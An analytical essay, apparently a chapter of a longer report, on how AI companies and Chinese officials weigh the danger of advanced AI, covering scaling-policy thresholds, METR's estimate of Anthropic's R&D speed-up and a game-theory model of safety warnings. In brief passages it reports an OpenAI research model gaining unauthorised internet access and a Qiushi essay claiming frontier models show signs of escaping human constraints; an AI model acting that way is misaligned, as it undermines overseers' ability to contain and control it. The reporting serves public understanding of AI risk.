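By 2017 the founders needed far more money for computing power. That July, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails OpenAI published. Musk wanted to be both chief executive and a major shareholder. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, told him this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought his bargaining showed that he did. They reminded him that they all feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

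In these exchanges the founders worried more about who would control AGI than about whether it would malfunction, so better evidence about accidents would not have reassured them. A developer that expects a victorious rival to dominate it will pause only if it is very confident that the rival will too. Given what these founders wrote about Hassabis, they would hardly have trusted him that much.

The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared but poor evidence of what Hassabis intended, just as no one could tell from Western records whether Able Archer had frightened Moscow. The founders responded by creating a new competitor to DeepMind, and in 2021 Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded another, Anthropic.

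### What would make a company act

Much as Jervis advised, the leading AI companies have written down in advance what would make them act. Their voluntary safety frameworks list the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Several of these abilities involve speeding up AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

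Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of meeting its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. The doubling counts only under certain conditions:

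- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic need not have seen the doubling happen. The threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" it.

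Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a level for AI that makes progress substantially faster than historical rates. A doubling of the pace of progress would have met Anthropic's threshold, fallen far short of OpenAI's fivefold one, and left Google DeepMind to decide whether the change was substantial. If all three companies had seen the same doubling, an outsider reading their announcements might have concluded that only Anthropic was worried.

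OpenAI has since revised its approach. On 18 November 2026 it published a framework covering a model's whole life cycle, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title is a user's wish that Google would crush both companies. Four days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the whole industry measure ability by perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text. A common measure would let companies compare how fast they are moving, though they could still disagree about what pace is too fast.

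### If a rival drops its safeguards

The frameworks also differ in what they let a company do when its rivals are less careful. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could lower a safeguard if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

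Anthropic reorganised its policy around the same difficulty in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping at least its existing level of protection for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One of its recommendations for the industry is that developers whose models reach certain levels of ability produce a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Some of these recommendations used to be promises, but Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

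The change was smaller than it looked, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic. In earlier versions, Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors in its contents.

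A company that wants safeguards but will keep them only if its rival does is in an assurance game. If it misjudges its rival, both can end up weakening their safeguards. Suppose two companies both score 10 on a scale of protection, and each may drop to one point above the other. The first wrongly thinks the second has fallen to 4, so it drops to 5. The second sees this correctly and drops to 6. Both are now well below 10, though the second was never mistaken about the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

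### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, had already disagreed with Anthropic about evidence before the autumn. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and pointed out that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

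The August report led to a narrower dispute. Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

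Both statements were true, but a reader who saw only the public one could have imagined a factor of 1.3 and would not have known that the company considered itself close to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The disagreement was largely about how to describe an uncertain number.

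METR had meanwhile been making its own measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

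On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results a grader can check. The estimate rested partly on an index that combines many tests into one score:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
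| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

This measurement is too imprecise to show whether progress has doubled. If we treat the 95% interval as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. American seismologists had the same trouble with Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit.

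The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so the later increase may look larger than it was. Its policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and a pace twice METR's baseline might be less than twice the policy's baseline.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

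In informal polls, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to reconcile this with a mere doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
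2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Doubling it takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the work has to increase further just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's guess for the total was about ten times.

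The result is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the agreement is weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose, and the same steps in Cotra's argument could have produced a figure half or twice as large. The steps still show why a company's staff might feel an enormous speed-up while its models improve only twice as fast.

### Met by expectation

Cotra wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors, and it was revising that description week by week. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its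 overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

In a report published the day before, Anthropic said it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for acting on expectations. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. If the pace of progress doubles and a company needs six months of results to be sure, it will have made what used to be a year's progress before it acts. Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence comes from such "lagging indicators".

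Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic expects from future models. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. American officials in the 1980s demanded near-certainty about Soviet tests and got no agreement for years. Anthropic accepted a much lower standard of proof for itself, which lets it act earlier, but a rival could conclude that Anthropic has invented the danger.

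Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans more security research and more tests of its models' behaviour. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

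METR disclosed weak points in that judgment. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

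If Anthropic gave its real reason for the redactions, it can't share the details that might convince a rival that self-improving AI is close without also helping that rival build it.

### A pause after an incident

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and wrote that it now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection.

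Developers can agree on an incident more easily than on a forecast, because whether a model reached the internet, for example, is a question of fact. They may still disagree about what the incident implies. One engineer might see it as a sign that models are learning to escape control, and another might blame a badly configured network, but both would want to stop and investigate.

The pause is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thinks its models are, because a short pause sets a company back very little. If losing eleven days is a ten-thousandth as bad as a disaster, a 0.01% chance of disaster is enough to justify the pause, and a company that puts the danger at 1% and one that puts it at 50% will both stop. They would act differently only if the pause had to last for months.

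### How a warning can speed up a rival

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, an effort to help defenders fix the flaws before attackers could use them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told an interviewer that Anthropic's presentation of the model was "fear-based marketing".

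*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a problem in game theory. Defenders learned from the announcement that they were in danger, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. A competitor that believes every word might still speed up. The warning gives it information about two of the four things one has to estimate about a rival: the danger, which is a reason to slow down, and the closeness of the race, which is a reason to speed up.

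In Haotian Ding's model, a company finds solid evidence of a hazard and chooses whether to publish it. The rival sees the warning, if there is one, and chooses whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate. It cannot see directly how advanced the company is. Six quantities matter:

- **q** is the probability that a company which has found such a hazard is also technically advanced. Let it be 0.6.
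- **u** is how likely the rival must think it that the company is advanced before accelerating is worthwhile. Let it be 0.4. A confirmed hazard raises u, because it makes rushing more dangerous.
- **H** and **L** are what the company loses if the rival accelerates. An advanced company has a lead to protect and loses H, here 3. A less advanced one loses L, here 1.
- **b** is the company's benefit from warning, which includes safer software and any outside reward. Let it be 2.
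- **x** is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

Warning also burdens the company, which must, for example, check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. The burden varies from case to case, and only the company knows how large it is. A company warns if b is greater than this burden plus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction.

If the rival never accelerated, advanced and less advanced companies would warn equally often. A warning would then leave the rival thinking that the company was 60% likely to be advanced, which is above the 40% it needs, so it would accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated, an advanced company would lose 3 by warning and gain only 2, so it would keep quiet. Warnings would come only from less advanced companies, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. The stable outcome lies in between, where the rival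 accelerates just often enough to keep its own belief at 40%. Ding's formula for it, when q is greater than u, is:

x = b / [H + (1 − q)u(H − L)/(q − u)]

With these numbers the bottom line is 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2, or 4.6, and x is 2/4.6, about 43%. (If the formula gives more than 1, the rival always accelerates.) Suppose that the cost of warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The table shows what happens when someone doubles the benefit, for instance by paying companies to report hazards:

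| | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that publish a hazard | 7% | 14% |
| Less advanced companies that publish one | 16% | 31% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the company is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate | 43% | 87% |

Companies publish twice as many warnings, and each is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Yet the rival's belief about the companies that warn has not changed. Checking only whether the warnings were accurate, or what rivals thought of the companies issuing them, would miss this effect.

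Warnings may still be worth having. Ding shows that if a company warns only to prevent an accident that would also harm itself, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though some provoke a rival. The company would not accept the drawbacks of warning, including the loss of its lead, unless the protection was worth more. But warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk if the company gains something else from them, such as publicity. In his remark, Altman in effect accused Anthropic of gaining in this way. If he was right, the warning could have been accurate and still have made an accident more likely.

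Ding also considers a confidential channel that lets a company tell defenders about a hazard without its rival finding out. In the paper's own example, which uses different numbers, the chance that a public warning provokes acceleration falls from 61% to 8% when a slightly less effective confidential channel is added. Advanced companies use the channel for some of their findings, and defenders learn of more hazards overall.

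The real case differs from the model because Anthropic published test results with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Mythos's ability from the warning alone. The public record does not show that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did expand its programme giving trusted security specialists access to its models, but that programme had been running since February and served a defensive purpose. There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress in general. It reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

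### Conviction and commercial interest

In August, Anthropic was more alarming in private than in public. The private report included the remark that acceleration might already exceed a factor of 2, and the public one did not. If Altman's phrase described Anthropic's general habit, the public report should have been the more alarming one. The difference counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates danger to sell its models, at least on this subject. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive, because a company might also play down its speed to avoid alarming regulators or alerting competitors.

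Investors give Anthropic reasons to understate the danger too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A company in that position has a strong interest in believing that it can manage the danger, and Jervis's Finns show how readily people come to believe what supports the decision they find more comfortable.

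OpenAI's founders had no customers to impress when they wrote the 2016 and 2017 emails, which suggests that their fear of a rival's AGI was sincere and not made up later for the public. But they were also bargaining over who would run the organisation, and their shared fear of Hassabis, even if sincere, was a convenient argument for both sides.

Anthropic's refusal to keep some safeguards unilaterally also fits both explanations. A company that cared only about money would refuse, but so would a worried company in an assurance game that expected its rivals to race. If rivals credibly agreed to the same safeguards, the worried company would accept, while the company that cared only about money would look for a new objection.

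A company's sacrifices are better evidence of how it judges the danger than its warnings are. InfoQ reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks, as Amodei repeated his call for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Within hours OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. A six-week delay is a sacrifice for a leading company, but a smaller one than committing to hold back for as long as the danger lasts.

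Many people were unmoved. One user quoted by InfoQ thought that Anthropic was exploiting the panic to win a protected position from the federal government, and that OpenAI was begging for a freeze before its money ran out. On this view, a company is greedy if it races and scheming if it slows down, so nothing it does could count in its favour. Soviet officers reasoned the same way when they found empty laboratories and concluded that the Americans had hidden the work well. Some Chinese developers also distrust Anthropic. A researcher at DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, wrote about his distrust and his part in the race in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an essay that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in September 2026.

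Well-informed sympathisers had discounted the companies' statements as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's estimate surprised so many people, since staff at the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The outsiders seem to have discounted the companies' claims too heavily, though some discounting made sense because a company might have said the same thing whether or not it was true. METR, an evaluator with access to the data, persuaded people whom Anthropic had not.

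Ding suggests going further and requiring companies to file confidential records of their safety tests with an overseer or an outside evaluator. The public would still see only the warnings a company chose to publish, but the overseer or evaluator could compare them with the unpublished findings and see whether the company was withholding mostly reassuring results or mostly frightening ones.

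## How Chinese officials, companies and scientists judge the danger of advanced AI

On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay describing six dangers of AI, which did not include losing control of it. The next day a standards committee under China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI safety framework. In the preface, the committee asked whether AI that improves itself might move beyond human prediction and control.

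An American looking for "the Chinese view" could have quoted either document. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Oxford China Policy Lab, advises anyone who wonders whether China takes AGI seriously to settle first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. The term AGI is used so loosely that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", where people joke that the place is all about bubbles.

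In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, draws a rough contrast between the two countries' debates. Lee thinks Americans mostly argue about safety versus speed, where safety concerns what a model might do, while Chinese officials argue about control versus speed, where control mainly means the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order. In Lee's account, some Chinese ministries push for control and others for speed, but neither group is chiefly worried about a model escaping human control.

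### The security ministry and the internet regulator

Chen's ministry spies abroad and hunts for political threats at home. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, carried his six risks, which in shortened form are:

1. Hostile forces can use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk.
2. AI makes it much easier to find flaws in software and attack networks.
3. Foreign spies can gather more secrets, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign AI products.
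4. Countries that lead in AI can hold others back with export controls and closed systems.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can damage public trust, and the law lags behind them.
6. AI is changing how armies fight.

Most of these dangers come from a human enemy. The fifth is that the technology itself goes wrong, but even there Chen wrote about bias and who is responsible for a machine's decision. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column, points out that he did not mention human extinction.

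Chen supported his fears with things that had already happened. On hacking, he cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On war, he cited the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which AI helped identify targets. On leaks, he mentioned "lobster", a kind of open-source AI agent that became a craze in China in early 2026 and could be hijacked by outsiders. He appears to count a danger as real when someone has demonstrated an ability and an enemy could use it. By that standard, a forecast of what future models will do, like the one behind Anthropic's November announcement, would not be enough. Anthropic had described Mythos partly to help defenders, and Chen used it as evidence that Chinese infrastructure was in danger.

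Chen's omission of runaway AI is weak evidence that he considers it impossible, because a minister responsible for catching spies would probably write about spies whatever he thought of other dangers. His remedies also fit his job. Lee lists stronger Party leadership, tighter rules for data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but not slowing AI development. Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" in Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

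The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has more direct power over companies. It handles content rules, algorithm registration, security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated material. It also supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework. According to Xinhua's announcement of the framework (2026), companies and research institutes helped draft it, and earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025.

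*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and wider effects on society. The preface lists new dangers, starting with automated cyberattacks, and then turns to the longer term. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether this outruns them. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, and a nine-page appendix deals with AI agents. But the committee also calls innovation the first priority. The framework offers guidelines, and a company that ignored the preface would probably get into less trouble than one whose chatbot insulted a Chinese leader.

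The two texts are harder to compare because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Translators render it as "security" in Chen's "security barrier" and as "safety" in the committee's "safety framework". Anyone who counts mentions of *anquan* to measure Chinese concern about runaway AI will also count references to censorship and counter-espionage. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Lee similarly asks whose control President Xi Jinping means when he calls for keeping AI under human control.

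### The economic ministries

The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favour moving fast. Both are central to the "AI+" programme, which the government set out in 2025. Cowhig lists its six fields as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show that people are using them.

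AI use in China is already enormous. Chen gave figures of more than 500 million users and 140 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. The daily total averages about 280,000 tokens per user, which is longer than most novels, so businesses and automated agents must account for much of it.

These ministries mostly fear that China will adopt AI too slowly. Yin Hejun, the science minister, expressed the underlying idea in an essay quoted in an online discussion of the Communist Party's views on AI, writing that "development is the greatest security". Someone who believes this will think a pause harms security as well as the economy, and so will need to see a much larger danger before accepting one. Yin also supported AI ethics and international cooperation, and Lee counts the science ministry among the bodies interested in the risks of the most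 advanced models, because it helped to issue trial rules for ethics reviews.

The division between control and speed is blurred. The industry ministry, for example, helped write the rules on labelling AI content. Every ministry also answers to the same Party leadership, which could shift all their positions if it changed its mind.

### The military

There is much less evidence about the People's Liberation Army's views. "Intelligentisation", its term for building AI into warfare, entered Chinese military writing more than a decade ago and became an official goal in 2019. Lee finds little sign in public doctrine of anyone arguing for restraint.

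Public doctrine, however, is poor evidence of what officers believe. The Soviet Union promised victory in a nuclear war in its manuals, but its planners did not expect to win one. Chinese officers may have private doubts about letting software choose targets, and those doubts would not appear in a doctrine meant to build confidence. Evidence from other countries' wars does seem to get attention. Chen concluded from watching them that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative. An army that learns mainly from other countries' wars will hear more about AI systems that worked than about those that nearly caused a disaster, because armies publicize their successes.

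### The companies

Chinese AI companies worry most immediately about the regulator. Lee thinks that politically sensitive output can put a company's future business at risk, and that companies find it hard to prioritise distant catastrophes when their political and commercial survival is already uncertain.

Some companies have nevertheless made promises about more extreme dangers. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul AI safety commitments. Others later joined a similar pledge in China. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for such dangers without publishing the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has found something frightening or has found nothing and sees no point in saying so.

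Chinese companies also have a reason to leave safety work to others. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews with China specialists, quotes Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, as saying that these companies see themselves as fast followers. He says they expect American companies to do the hard work on security and on making models behave as intended, and they plan to build on it. Such a company may think advanced AI is quite dangerous and still hurry, because it expects the leader to face the danger first and publish a solution. That plan depends on the leader publishing, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence about self-improvement from METR's report because it might help competitors.

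### Scientists who worry about loss of control

Some Chinese scientists were worried about advanced AI before most of the companies existed. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about it in 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built some of China's first large language models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. The framework draws on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should rise as fast as ability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

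Of all the Chinese groups, these scientists probably have the standard of evidence closest to that of American safety researchers. They test models for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to do harm, but their power is limited. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, explains that the association is a coalition of existing organisations with limited resources. This arrangement meant the government could hear from several organisations without choosing one, but the government did not create an agency with its own authority.

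The scientists do get a hearing. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a dialogue with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The scientists' position resembles that of the Soviet physicists who argued against missile defence. Officials repeated what those physicists said, but historians still can't show that the physicists changed a leader's mind.

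### A sentence in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI under the byline Qing Yuan. The essay discussed deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military software that might escalate a conflict by mistake, then described a danger it called "more alarming". It said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect, perhaps even endangering human survival.

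This is one sentence in a 17-paragraph essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his judgment and some reasons for caution. Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a sign of a policy change, and it does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The warnings about unexpected goals and human survival are clear in either translation.

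The essay seems less of a sudden departure when read alongside the year's other official texts. Xinhua's commentary of 19 July 2026 quotes the speech in which Xi compared AI to a fine horse.

| Text, all from 2026 | On loss of control | On development |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, 17 July | Measures to prevent it need timely improvement | The horse should run both fast and steadily |
| Chen's essay, 13 September | Absent from the six risks | Innovation is the main driving force |
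| Safety framework, 14 September | Self-improving AI might outrun human control | Innovation is the first priority |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November | Models already show signs of escaping human constraints | Industry needs reasonable room to experiment |

Three of the four texts mention loss of control, and the language gets stronger between July and November. All four also firmly support development. Four texts are a small sample, and a different selection might show a different trend. But these suggest that officials can grow more concerned without becoming more willing to give something up, and Jervis insisted on separating the two.

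The more often *Qiushi* prints such sentences when no policy follows, the less this one should change an outsider's mind. Suppose an observer sees a 20% chance that China's leaders treat loss of control as a serious priority, and a 60% chance that such a sentence would appear in *Qiushi* this year if they did. If the chance of it appearing would be 20% if they did not, the sentence triples the odds, and the observer should move to 43%. If editors print alarming sentences fairly freely and that chance would be 40%, the observer should move only to 27%. Scholars could help settle this by counting how many of the journal's past warnings on other subjects came before new rules or spending.

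On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shortened version of the essay and kept the sentence about human survival. This shows that the claim was not quickly withdrawn, but little else, because the editors reprinted most of the surrounding section unchanged. The essay's proposals are more informative. The author wants cooperation to start with the least sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings, to build trust. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was close would be unlikely to start there. The clearest sign of a new policy would be a rule on when developers must stop training a model, or a large budget for testing models.

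### One technology among many

Americans who study China often say that its leaders see AI as a way to improve many industries, while Americans see it as a race for a single prize. Thompson, an American journalist, compares the two attitudes to polytheism and monotheism. China's AI+ policy supports the comparison because it covers many industries and sets targets for how many people and firms use AI, not for how capable the best model is.

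But the comparison makes AI sound less important to Beijing than it is. Sheehan, whose interview Thompson uses to illustrate it, also says that AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about". Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that the Party's practical policy doesn't mean it is indifferent to AGI. The state builds the computing centres, pays for the research, and expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the current Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. In 2017, readers could still take the Chinese term for AGI to mean only "general-purpose AI".

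So the difference is real, but it is more about what AI is for than how much it matters. It could still greatly affect a race, because a country that expects to profit from using AI loses less by coming second. The game described earlier assumes that second place is worth nothing. Under that assumption, developers race whatever their rivals do when the danger is below 16.7%, and pause whatever their rivals do when it is above 20%.

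If second place is worth half as much as first, a shared pause is worth 0.75 to each developer. Racing alone is still worth 1 − 3p, so it is better than a shared pause only when the danger is below 8.3%. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 2.75(1 − p)² − 2 and pausing is worth 0.5 − 2.5p, which makes the upper threshold 9.1%. If two developers both put the danger at 12%, one that thinks second place is worthless would race, and one that values it at half of first place would pause.

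Many American officials think coming second in AI would be very bad. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that if the United States loses AI to China, it's all over. He is assuming that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China such an advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. Americans who assume that Chinese leaders share Bessent's view of what winning would bring will expect them to race harder than those leaders' own beliefs would lead them to.

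### AGI through robots

A second claim is that Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world. In Qian's account for ChinaTalk, many of them share Silicon Valley's interest in AI that improves itself but doubt that it can reach human level inside a computer. They think it will need a body, or at least a great deal of feedback from real objects. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found leading state-funded institutes pursuing this approach, though large models still received a significant share of Chinese investment.

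If these scientists are right, AGI should arrive more gradually, because robots have to be built and take time to move, while programmers can run thousands of software experiments at once. People who expect slow progress will also expect some warning of danger, so they have less reason to stop early.

The companies' own statements don't fit the claim well. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call L5 AI, which would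 manage its own improvement without people.

Some of this may be salesmanship. Wu had customers to impress and Liang was speaking to investors, although his remarks weren't meant for the public. Still, if everyone in China thought that AGI required robots, executives would have little reason to promise investors a model that trains itself. China appears to have two schools of thought, one strong in state institutes and the other in companies that sell software. The standards committee's warning about self-improving algorithms was closer to the second.

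jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That difference would matter because a developer who pictures AGI as a very good employee will worry about misuse and mistakes, while one who pictures something far cleverer than its makers will worry about whether its makers can stop it. Wu's remark is an obvious exception, so the impression may hold for only some companies.

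### Pulling the plug

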